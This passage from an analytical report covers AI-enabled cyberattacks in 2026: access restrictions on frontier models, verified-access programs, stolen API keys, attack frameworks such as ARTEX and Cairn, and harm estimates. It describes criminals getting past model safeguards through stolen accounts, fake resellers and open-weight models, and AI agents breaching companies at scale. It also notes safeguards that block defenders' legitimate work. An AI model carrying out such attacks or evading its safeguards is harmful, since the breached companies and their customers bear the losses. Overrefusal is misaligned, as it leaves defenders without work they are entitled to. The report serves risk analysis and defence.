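The most restrictive measure is to keep the strongest models from most people. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software under Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and that the group allowed to use it had grown from about 50 organizations to roughly 200.

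Anthropic's September account covers December 2025 to August 2026. All the cyber misuse it describes involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, and Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Limited access to the models and the short time they had been available could also explain why it found no misuse.

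**Limited access** is a good explanation for the Mythos result, since a criminal would have had to get in through one of a small number of known organizations. It can't explain the result for Fable, which anyone could pay to use. Anthropic also found one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so at least one person willing to break the rules had gained access to a model of this kind.

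Fable's short availability probably limited how much attackers used it. The public had it for at most 12 weeks of a nine-month period, and an access disruption noted in Anthropic's launch announcement may have shortened that further. Fable also cost twice as much as Opus. An attacker whose system already worked with Opus had little reason to switch to Fable that summer, unless somebody else was paying.

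The safeguards are also a plausible explanation. When someone asks Fable about certain risky topics, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. This keeps Fable's full ability out of an attacker's reach, but any resulting misuse could be counted as misuse of Opus even though the attacker chose Fable.

The finding is therefore encouraging but weak. It would help to know how many attempts the safeguards blocked. A high number would suggest that the safeguards explain the finding, while a very low one would suggest that attackers had hardly tried.

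It also doesn't contradict the Talos study, because Fable adds classifiers and rerouting to its trained refusals. These added safeguards could work even if refusals alone are easy to overcome.

### Verified access, and what it costs defenders

Tighter limits also affect the people who protect networks. Anthropic admitted at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

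Anthropic and OpenAI now offer fewer restrictions to people whose identity and work they have checked. This addresses the central difficulty more directly than a better detector would, because the company no longer has to guess from the request alone who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak program had these levels at the start of December 2026:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
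|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking patches |
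| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized tests and research into flaws |

All three of Anthropic's levels include Mythos models. OpenAI is more restrictive with its newest general models. Daybreak Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an organization needs Daybreak Red for that. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires a separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

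Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level, and it normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse. Both companies warn that their safeguards may block some legitimate work by approved users.

The checks take time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is making Red Team applications take longer. Even two days is slow for a company when an intruder is already copying its files, so defenders have to apply before they need access.

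Small firms and independent researchers have more difficulty getting access. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of its work. Individuals can get only the lowest level of access from either company. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company may also turn away organizations because of the legal environment they operate in, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

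Criminals who use open-weight models don't have to apply to a company for access. If limits on access stop few attackers, their main effect is to slow down defenders who follow the rules. If the limits keep attackers from abilities that no other available model has, the delay to defenders may be worth it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, argues for the second view. It describes a limited "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

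The companies are also trying to lower defenders' costs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. These programs help only if recipients have staff to fix the flaws the models find.

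### Stolen accounts and false resellers

Businesses often connect their software to a model with an access key, a long code that works like a password and charges the use to their account. Anthropic found thieves selling stolen keys, using them to run attacks at the owners' expense, and using the owners' names to conceal their own identities.

GTG-50029, the political hacker, ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In cases like these, the company first has to notice that some of the activity on a customer's account is someone else's. If it then closes the account, it also cuts off a paying customer who has done nothing wrong.

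The extortionist GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then broke into the testing system of a company that sells AI products, took its keys for several AI providers, and switched his attacks to those keys. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

One criminal's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. This is some evidence that restricting access works, at least against one determined criminal. It also suggests that criminals want the strongest models enough to work hard to get them.

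Other criminals supply attackers with stolen accounts. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group then sold to other resellers.

Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never compromised its own. It can still limit how long a stolen key works, and a key that expired after a week couldn't have supported a three-week campaign. Its verification program requires members of Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on December 15, 2026.

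Attackers can get around a ban with a stolen account, but the model will still have its safeguards unless the account has verified access, for which the company has deliberately relaxed them. Verified accounts are presumably the most valuable to steal, which is a good reason for the stricter rules.

### Models that nobody can switch off

None of these measures affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own equipment, as BOSSAI's operator did.

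The value of restricting a commercial model depends on how much better it is than the best open-weight model. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out one to two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In an independent evaluation discussed in a commentary on the law and security site Lawfare, Kimi performed competitively with them on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

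If that pattern holds for newer models, restrictions matter least for routine work, such as trying stolen passwords and sorting files. The ARTEX campaigns in South Korea suggest that open-weight models already do this work well enough. Restrictions should matter more for discovering zero-days, but even there they only delay attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how fast open-weight models improve.

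### What happens when a framework is withdrawn?

GTG-1002 built its own scaffolding in 2025. Anthropic says public attack frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Cox (2026) says in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that ARTEX users can connect whichever model they prefer.

The makers of these frameworks can withdraw them, and two did so in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the open-source CyberStrikeAI in late September. In October, an attacker used it to direct 44 agents that searched for exploitable weaknesses at 19 or more organizations, most of them in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). Investigators didn't know which models the attacker used.

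On November 26, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because attackers were using it and similar tools. It kept a closed edition for verified companies only. By then, people had copied the open-source version more than 1,300 times on GitHub, and some independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

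It's too early to measure the effect of that decision, but ARTEX is an earlier example. Its developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, and somebody published an English translation the same day. The Hacker News reports that fewer than 10 new ARTEX consoles appeared on the internet per week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 per week after the removal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count, in late November. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 computers with exposed consoles at the beginning of November, but her figure comes from a different company's scans and may not be directly comparable.

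The growth in consoles shows that removing the original didn't make ARTEX hard to get. The removal didn't necessarily cause that growth, because news of the attacks was spreading at the same time and probably attracted attackers, researchers and curious people. Nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared if the developer had left the original online.

Attackers can also change tools. The intruder in Microsoft's internet provider case replaced his CyberStrikeAI console with a modified ARTEX, on the same infrastructure.

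Cox asked people who host copies of ARTEX why they keep them online. One, who uses the name Racem, said that deleting his copy would remove "the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability." Another, Jiwoo Jung, refused a takedown request from someone who said an attacker had used ARTEX against his own service. Jung thinks defenders need to understand such tools.

Racem is right that deleting one copy would change little. But every host can make the same argument, and a maintained version with fixes is more useful to attackers too. If every public copy disappeared, people who had saved the code could still use it, but newcomers would have more trouble finding a working version they trust.

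Withdrawing a tool therefore works best before it becomes popular. After that, withdrawal mainly keeps attackers from getting further improvements from the original developer. ThreatBook can still keep the features of its closed edition away from people it hasn't verified, as long as nobody leaks them.

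## What does the record imply about the risk from more capable models?

More capable models will probably lead to more break-ins, because agents can already attack hundreds of companies at little cost. It's much less certain that harm will grow at the same rate, because that depends on how much each break-in costs the victim, how quickly defenders fix their systems, and how much of the stolen material criminals can use.

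### Expected harm as a product of four numbers

Expected harm is the average harm one would predict after allowing for the chance that attacks fail. For cyberattacks, a simple formula is:

expected harm = campaigns × targets per campaign × success rate × loss per success

More capable models could increase total harm even if the average attack gets no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers who supervise their agents closely run 20 campaigns a year against 50 companies each, get into 4% of the companies, and cause an average loss of $200,000 per victim. That makes 40 victims and $8 million in harm. If better agents let the same people run 60 campaigns a year against 500 companies each, with the same success rate and average loss, there would be 1,200 victims and $240 million in harm, which is 30 times as much.

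The increase would be smaller if the agents did poorer work or mostly got into small companies. With a success rate of 1% and an average loss of $50,000, the 60 campaigns would cause $15 million in harm, which is still almost twice the original figure.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but combines the first two numbers into one. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have caused without AI. To compare ways of releasing a model, it multiplies the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's service and lower for one with restricted access. The factor can be higher than 1 for an open-weight model, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

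The formula is only a starting point, because the four numbers affect one another. For example, stolen card numbers may sell for less if many more of them reach the market, and the success rate may fall as the easiest victims secure their systems.

### Do more autonomous attacks do more damage?

Autonomy mainly raises the number of campaigns and targets rather than severity, which is the loss per successful attack. An attack can do enormous damage even when a person directs every step. To continue the invented example, suppose a team spends a year on one payment company and has a 50% chance of causing a $500 million loss. This adds $250 million to expected harm, slightly more than all 60 automated campaigns together.

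The two attacks on software providers by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates show the same separation, since the less autonomous one reached more customers. AI agents carried out one attack almost entirely, and it reached about 200 of the provider's customers. In the other, Claude's role was closer to assistance, but Anthropic says the attacker took data from thousands of customer organizations. The number of customers affected doesn't measure how much they lost.

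The system the attacker got into mattered most in these cases. Another group of affiliates reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, directed Claude's work inside victims' networks and took registry data on more than half a million companies from the North African authority it broke into.

Autonomy can still make a severe attack more likely, because an agent that tries more targets has more chances to find a valuable one. Suppose one company in 1,000 has access to something whose loss would be disastrous. An attacker who tries 50 companies at random has about a 5% chance of trying at least one such company, and an attacker who tries 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

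### Estimating AI's effect stage by stage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to replace invented numbers with considered estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the yearly economic damage, with and without AI, from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

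The chance of success comes from the stages in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so the chances multiply. For example, an attack with three stages whose hypothetical chances are 90%, 90% and 20% would succeed about 16% of the time. If a model raised the 20% chance to 40%, the attack's success rate would double, but raising one of the 90% chances to 100% would increase it by only a ninth. So a model can help with most of an attack and still make little difference if it doesn't help with the hardest stage.

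Nobody has data on how much a model raises each of these chances. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate the increases from performance on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. The experts judged how attackers would do if their AI could solve progressively harder tasks. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers and then revised them. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a range of possible damage.

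Nine human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell in espionage by top states and in ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder these attackers, but their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The fall may therefore be due more to the method than to any effect of AI on these attackers.

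Across the scenarios, AI raised both the number and the quality of attacks, and no single factor dominated. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. That fits poorly with the 2026 cases, in which individual attackers went after hundreds of targets or more. The simulated experts had expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back.

The results depend heavily on who does the estimating. In the scenario that both groups judged, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also made odd mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently after overlooking that baseline.

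The estimates also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a review from a workshop, finds few publications on such methods, so there is little to check the numbers against. The model is most useful for showing which of the four factors two people disagree about.

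### What can totals show?

Counts of exploited software flaws rose sharply in 2026:

| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days attackers used, per month | 8 on average in 2025 | 11 earlier in the year, 22 in August |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August |
| All flaws disclosed, per month | | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August |

All of these figures come from Google. Otto reported the zero-day figures, and Greig (2026) reported the others in *Google*, a news story for The Record. The increase in zero-days looks like a break with the past. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and described the numbers as stabilizing. If attackers used 11 in each of the first seven months of 2026 and 22 in August, they had already used 99 by the end of August.

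August could still be an outlier, because zero-days don't turn up independently. In late August, for example, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, and one such attack adds two to the count. If zero-days did turn up independently, at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur less than once in 400 months.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days." The counts only partly support this explanation. If they are comparable, zero-days made up about 70% of exploited flaws in both years, so zero-days and already known flaws grew at about the same rate.

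Attackers can move fast once a flaw is public. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who are also believed to have used models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations. In one network, they went from a first foothold to administrator control within minutes. Greig reports that after a flaw in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed in February, one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. These cases don't show how much slower the same groups would have been without AI.

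Figures on losses are even less precise. Anterola and colleagues cite an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, a figure that excludes unreported losses. If AI added $50 billion a year, the worldwide estimate would be too imprecise to show the increase.

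None of these totals isolates AI's share. An exploited flaw doesn't show whether a person or a model found it, and a loss report rarely shows how the attacker worked. Defenders' use of AI also affects the counts. Disclosures rise when software makers use models to find more of their own flaws, even if attackers do nothing new, and investigators with better tools will recognize more zero-day attacks.

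### Where the $50 figure comes from

In October 2026, news reports described a hacker who had used AI to break into more than 100 companies at a cost of about $50 per company. The reports were based on a study that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, gave to Reuters before publication. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reprints the Reuters story.

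Fagerland searched the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source system for running teams of AI agents. He found about two dozen copies being used for malicious purposes, and he could watch what their agents did. The most active user was a Chinese speaker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on September 25. His instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October his agents, which apparently used DeepSeek and Claude Code, had tried more than 1,200 sites. Reuters examined the records itself and identified victims, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

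The $50 is the average cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model output, and dividing that by 100 successes gives $50. Each attempt cost about $4, which roughly matches the $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). The estimate covers only model use, not servers or the hacker's time.

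More of the formula's values are known for this campaign than for most. It was a single campaign with about 1,200 targets and a success rate of about 8%, which gives roughly 100 successes. A typical success took 23 hours, so together they required about 2,300 hours of work in roughly three weeks. The agents must have attacked several sites at once around the clock, which a person would have struggled to supervise.

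The record doesn't show how much was lost in each successful break-in. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that he had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said he had broken into a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was still investigating a site run by one of its suppliers. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but the campaign may have done much less harm than "100 companies hacked" suggests.

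Other campaigns have clearly done damage. In a spree that the security company Gambit documented in September, attackers used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records, according to the same story.

### What would count as too dangerous?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, some of which set thresholds for when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies in July 2026:

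| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
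| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm, while OpenAI defines its two by what a model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's earlier framework covered cyberattacks without settling on a threshold, and the February version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it restricted access to Mythos even though no threshold required it to.

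Hardly any of this wording includes a number that an outsider could check, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists some exceptions. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early OpenAI draft set one at a doubling of attackers' productivity on important tasks, but the company later removed it. The $50 breaches would meet Magic's threshold if a comparable break-in used to cost more than $500, which seems likely, since a hired tester would charge far more than that for 23 hours of work. Few people, however, would consider the hacking of a product support site catastrophic. A cost threshold can detect growth in the scale of attacks that a threshold for severe harm could miss, but attacks that do little damage can also cross it.

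### Do capability tests measure what mattered?

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models independently of their developers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, summarizes their results for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the US center's test of writing exploits, it scored 57.2, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1.

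These results are good evidence that models' abilities are growing quickly. The simulated attack also tests some of the persistence that mattered in real cases, because a model must work through a long chain of steps. But the network had no active defenders, and Anterola and colleagues note that tests on a 32-step network of this kind give every model the same way in. Real attackers can look for another way in or another victim. When the Cairn hacker's agents found no weakness in one large company's main website, they searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and worked on it for hours until they reported a way in.

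The risk from attacks at scale is harder to test. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and where the rate falls in that range matters a great deal to a single company defending itself. An attacker with 1,200 targets may care more about how much each attempt costs and how many can run at once, which a score out of ten doesn't measure.

A model's score also doesn't show what an attacker can do with the same model and better scaffolding. The ARTEX attackers used mid-tier open-weight models, the Cairn campaign used commercially available ones, and Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its strongest models. The government tests are therefore better evidence of what attackers may be able to do once similar models are widely available than of what caused the harm in 2026.

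### The case that harm will grow with autonomy

People who expect harm to grow can point to the first two numbers in the formula. The need for supervision used to limit how many companies one person could attack, and that limit is disappearing. At $4 per attempt, it makes sense to attack companies that were never worth a skilled person's time. Otto quotes a passage in which Google expects attackers to keep using such systems because they are easy to start with, simple to extend and have "massive scaling potential."

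There are also many weak targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, highlights organizations with few resources and old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't use AI defenses. If success rates against them stay roughly constant, harm grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found that they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey treats weapons and cyberattacks as one category, so it doesn't show how much of the risk the experts attributed to cyberattacks.

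### The case that human bottlenecks will limit it

On another view, breaking in was never the main difficulty. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 40 hours on the technical side of each attack and 20 hours negotiating and laundering the payment (these numbers are invented). If agents take over all the technical work, the gang still needs 20 hours per victim, so it can handle at most three times as many victims as before. A model that is better at hacking wouldn't raise that limit.

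The best estimate from a real case is a modest speedup. Russian-speaking extortionists used the AI coding tool Cursor against seven companies, and many of the commands failed at first. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes Eyal Sela of Gambit, which investigated the attacks, as saying that AI probably made the group "30, 40, 50 percent faster." Sela's figure is an impression, and the group supervised its agent closely.

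The argument works better for ransom than for other crimes. A thief can sell 600,000 card records in bulk without negotiating with the cardholders. Even a ransom gang with access to more victims than it can handle could increase its income without adding staff, by concentrating on the victims most likely to pay.

Attacks can harm victims without earning the attacker any money. A company has to investigate and clean up after a break-in whether or not the intruder profits. The political hacker who exposed party supporters didn't need to make money.

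### The case that defenders will gain more

The maker of a program can search it for flaws before attackers do and fix them for everyone, which gives defenders one clear advantage. The best evidence that AI strengthens this advantage comes from Mosk, who compared the 13 large American firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported to them.

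Attackers apparently didn't benefit from this new information. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

The share fell because the total number of flaws grew, while the number exploited stayed the same. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000, the share is 1.4%. If the firm then discloses 2,500 flaws (an invented number) and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6%. So Mosk's study shows that defenders can find and publish many more flaws without helping attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Some of the extra flaws might have led to attacks later if nobody had found them, and a study of a few months can't measure that benefit.

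Direct contests between agents also slightly favor defense. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents fixed 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents got in through 28.3%. When the defenders also had to keep the systems running and block every intrusion, as a real company would want, their lead was no longer statistically significant.

A flaw also remains exploitable until customers install the vendor's fix. Mosk's data show when vendors fixed flaws, but not when customers installed the patches. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks, so progress on one can be wasted if the other falls behind. For example, Norland Freight's two IT employees gain little if 10,000 flaws are discovered each month while they are still installing last month's patches. Until they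 catch up, attackers can use each patch to work out the flaw it fixes, as exploit_agent was built to do.

### Where the three views part

The first two views differ on how the average loss changes as the number of break-ins grows. If criminals can't follow up on most of the access their agents obtain, many victims will lose little more than the cost of cleaning up, and harm will grow much more slowly than the number of break-ins. The Cairn campaign would be a good test, but nobody has published what its 100 or so victims lost.

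The dispute between the first and third views is mostly about the time between a patch's release and its installation. At the large software makers Mosk studied, AI seems to help defenders at least as much as attackers. At companies that patch late, the same discoveries may help attackers more. Both views could therefore be right about different companies, with the best-protected becoming safer while attacks on the others increase.
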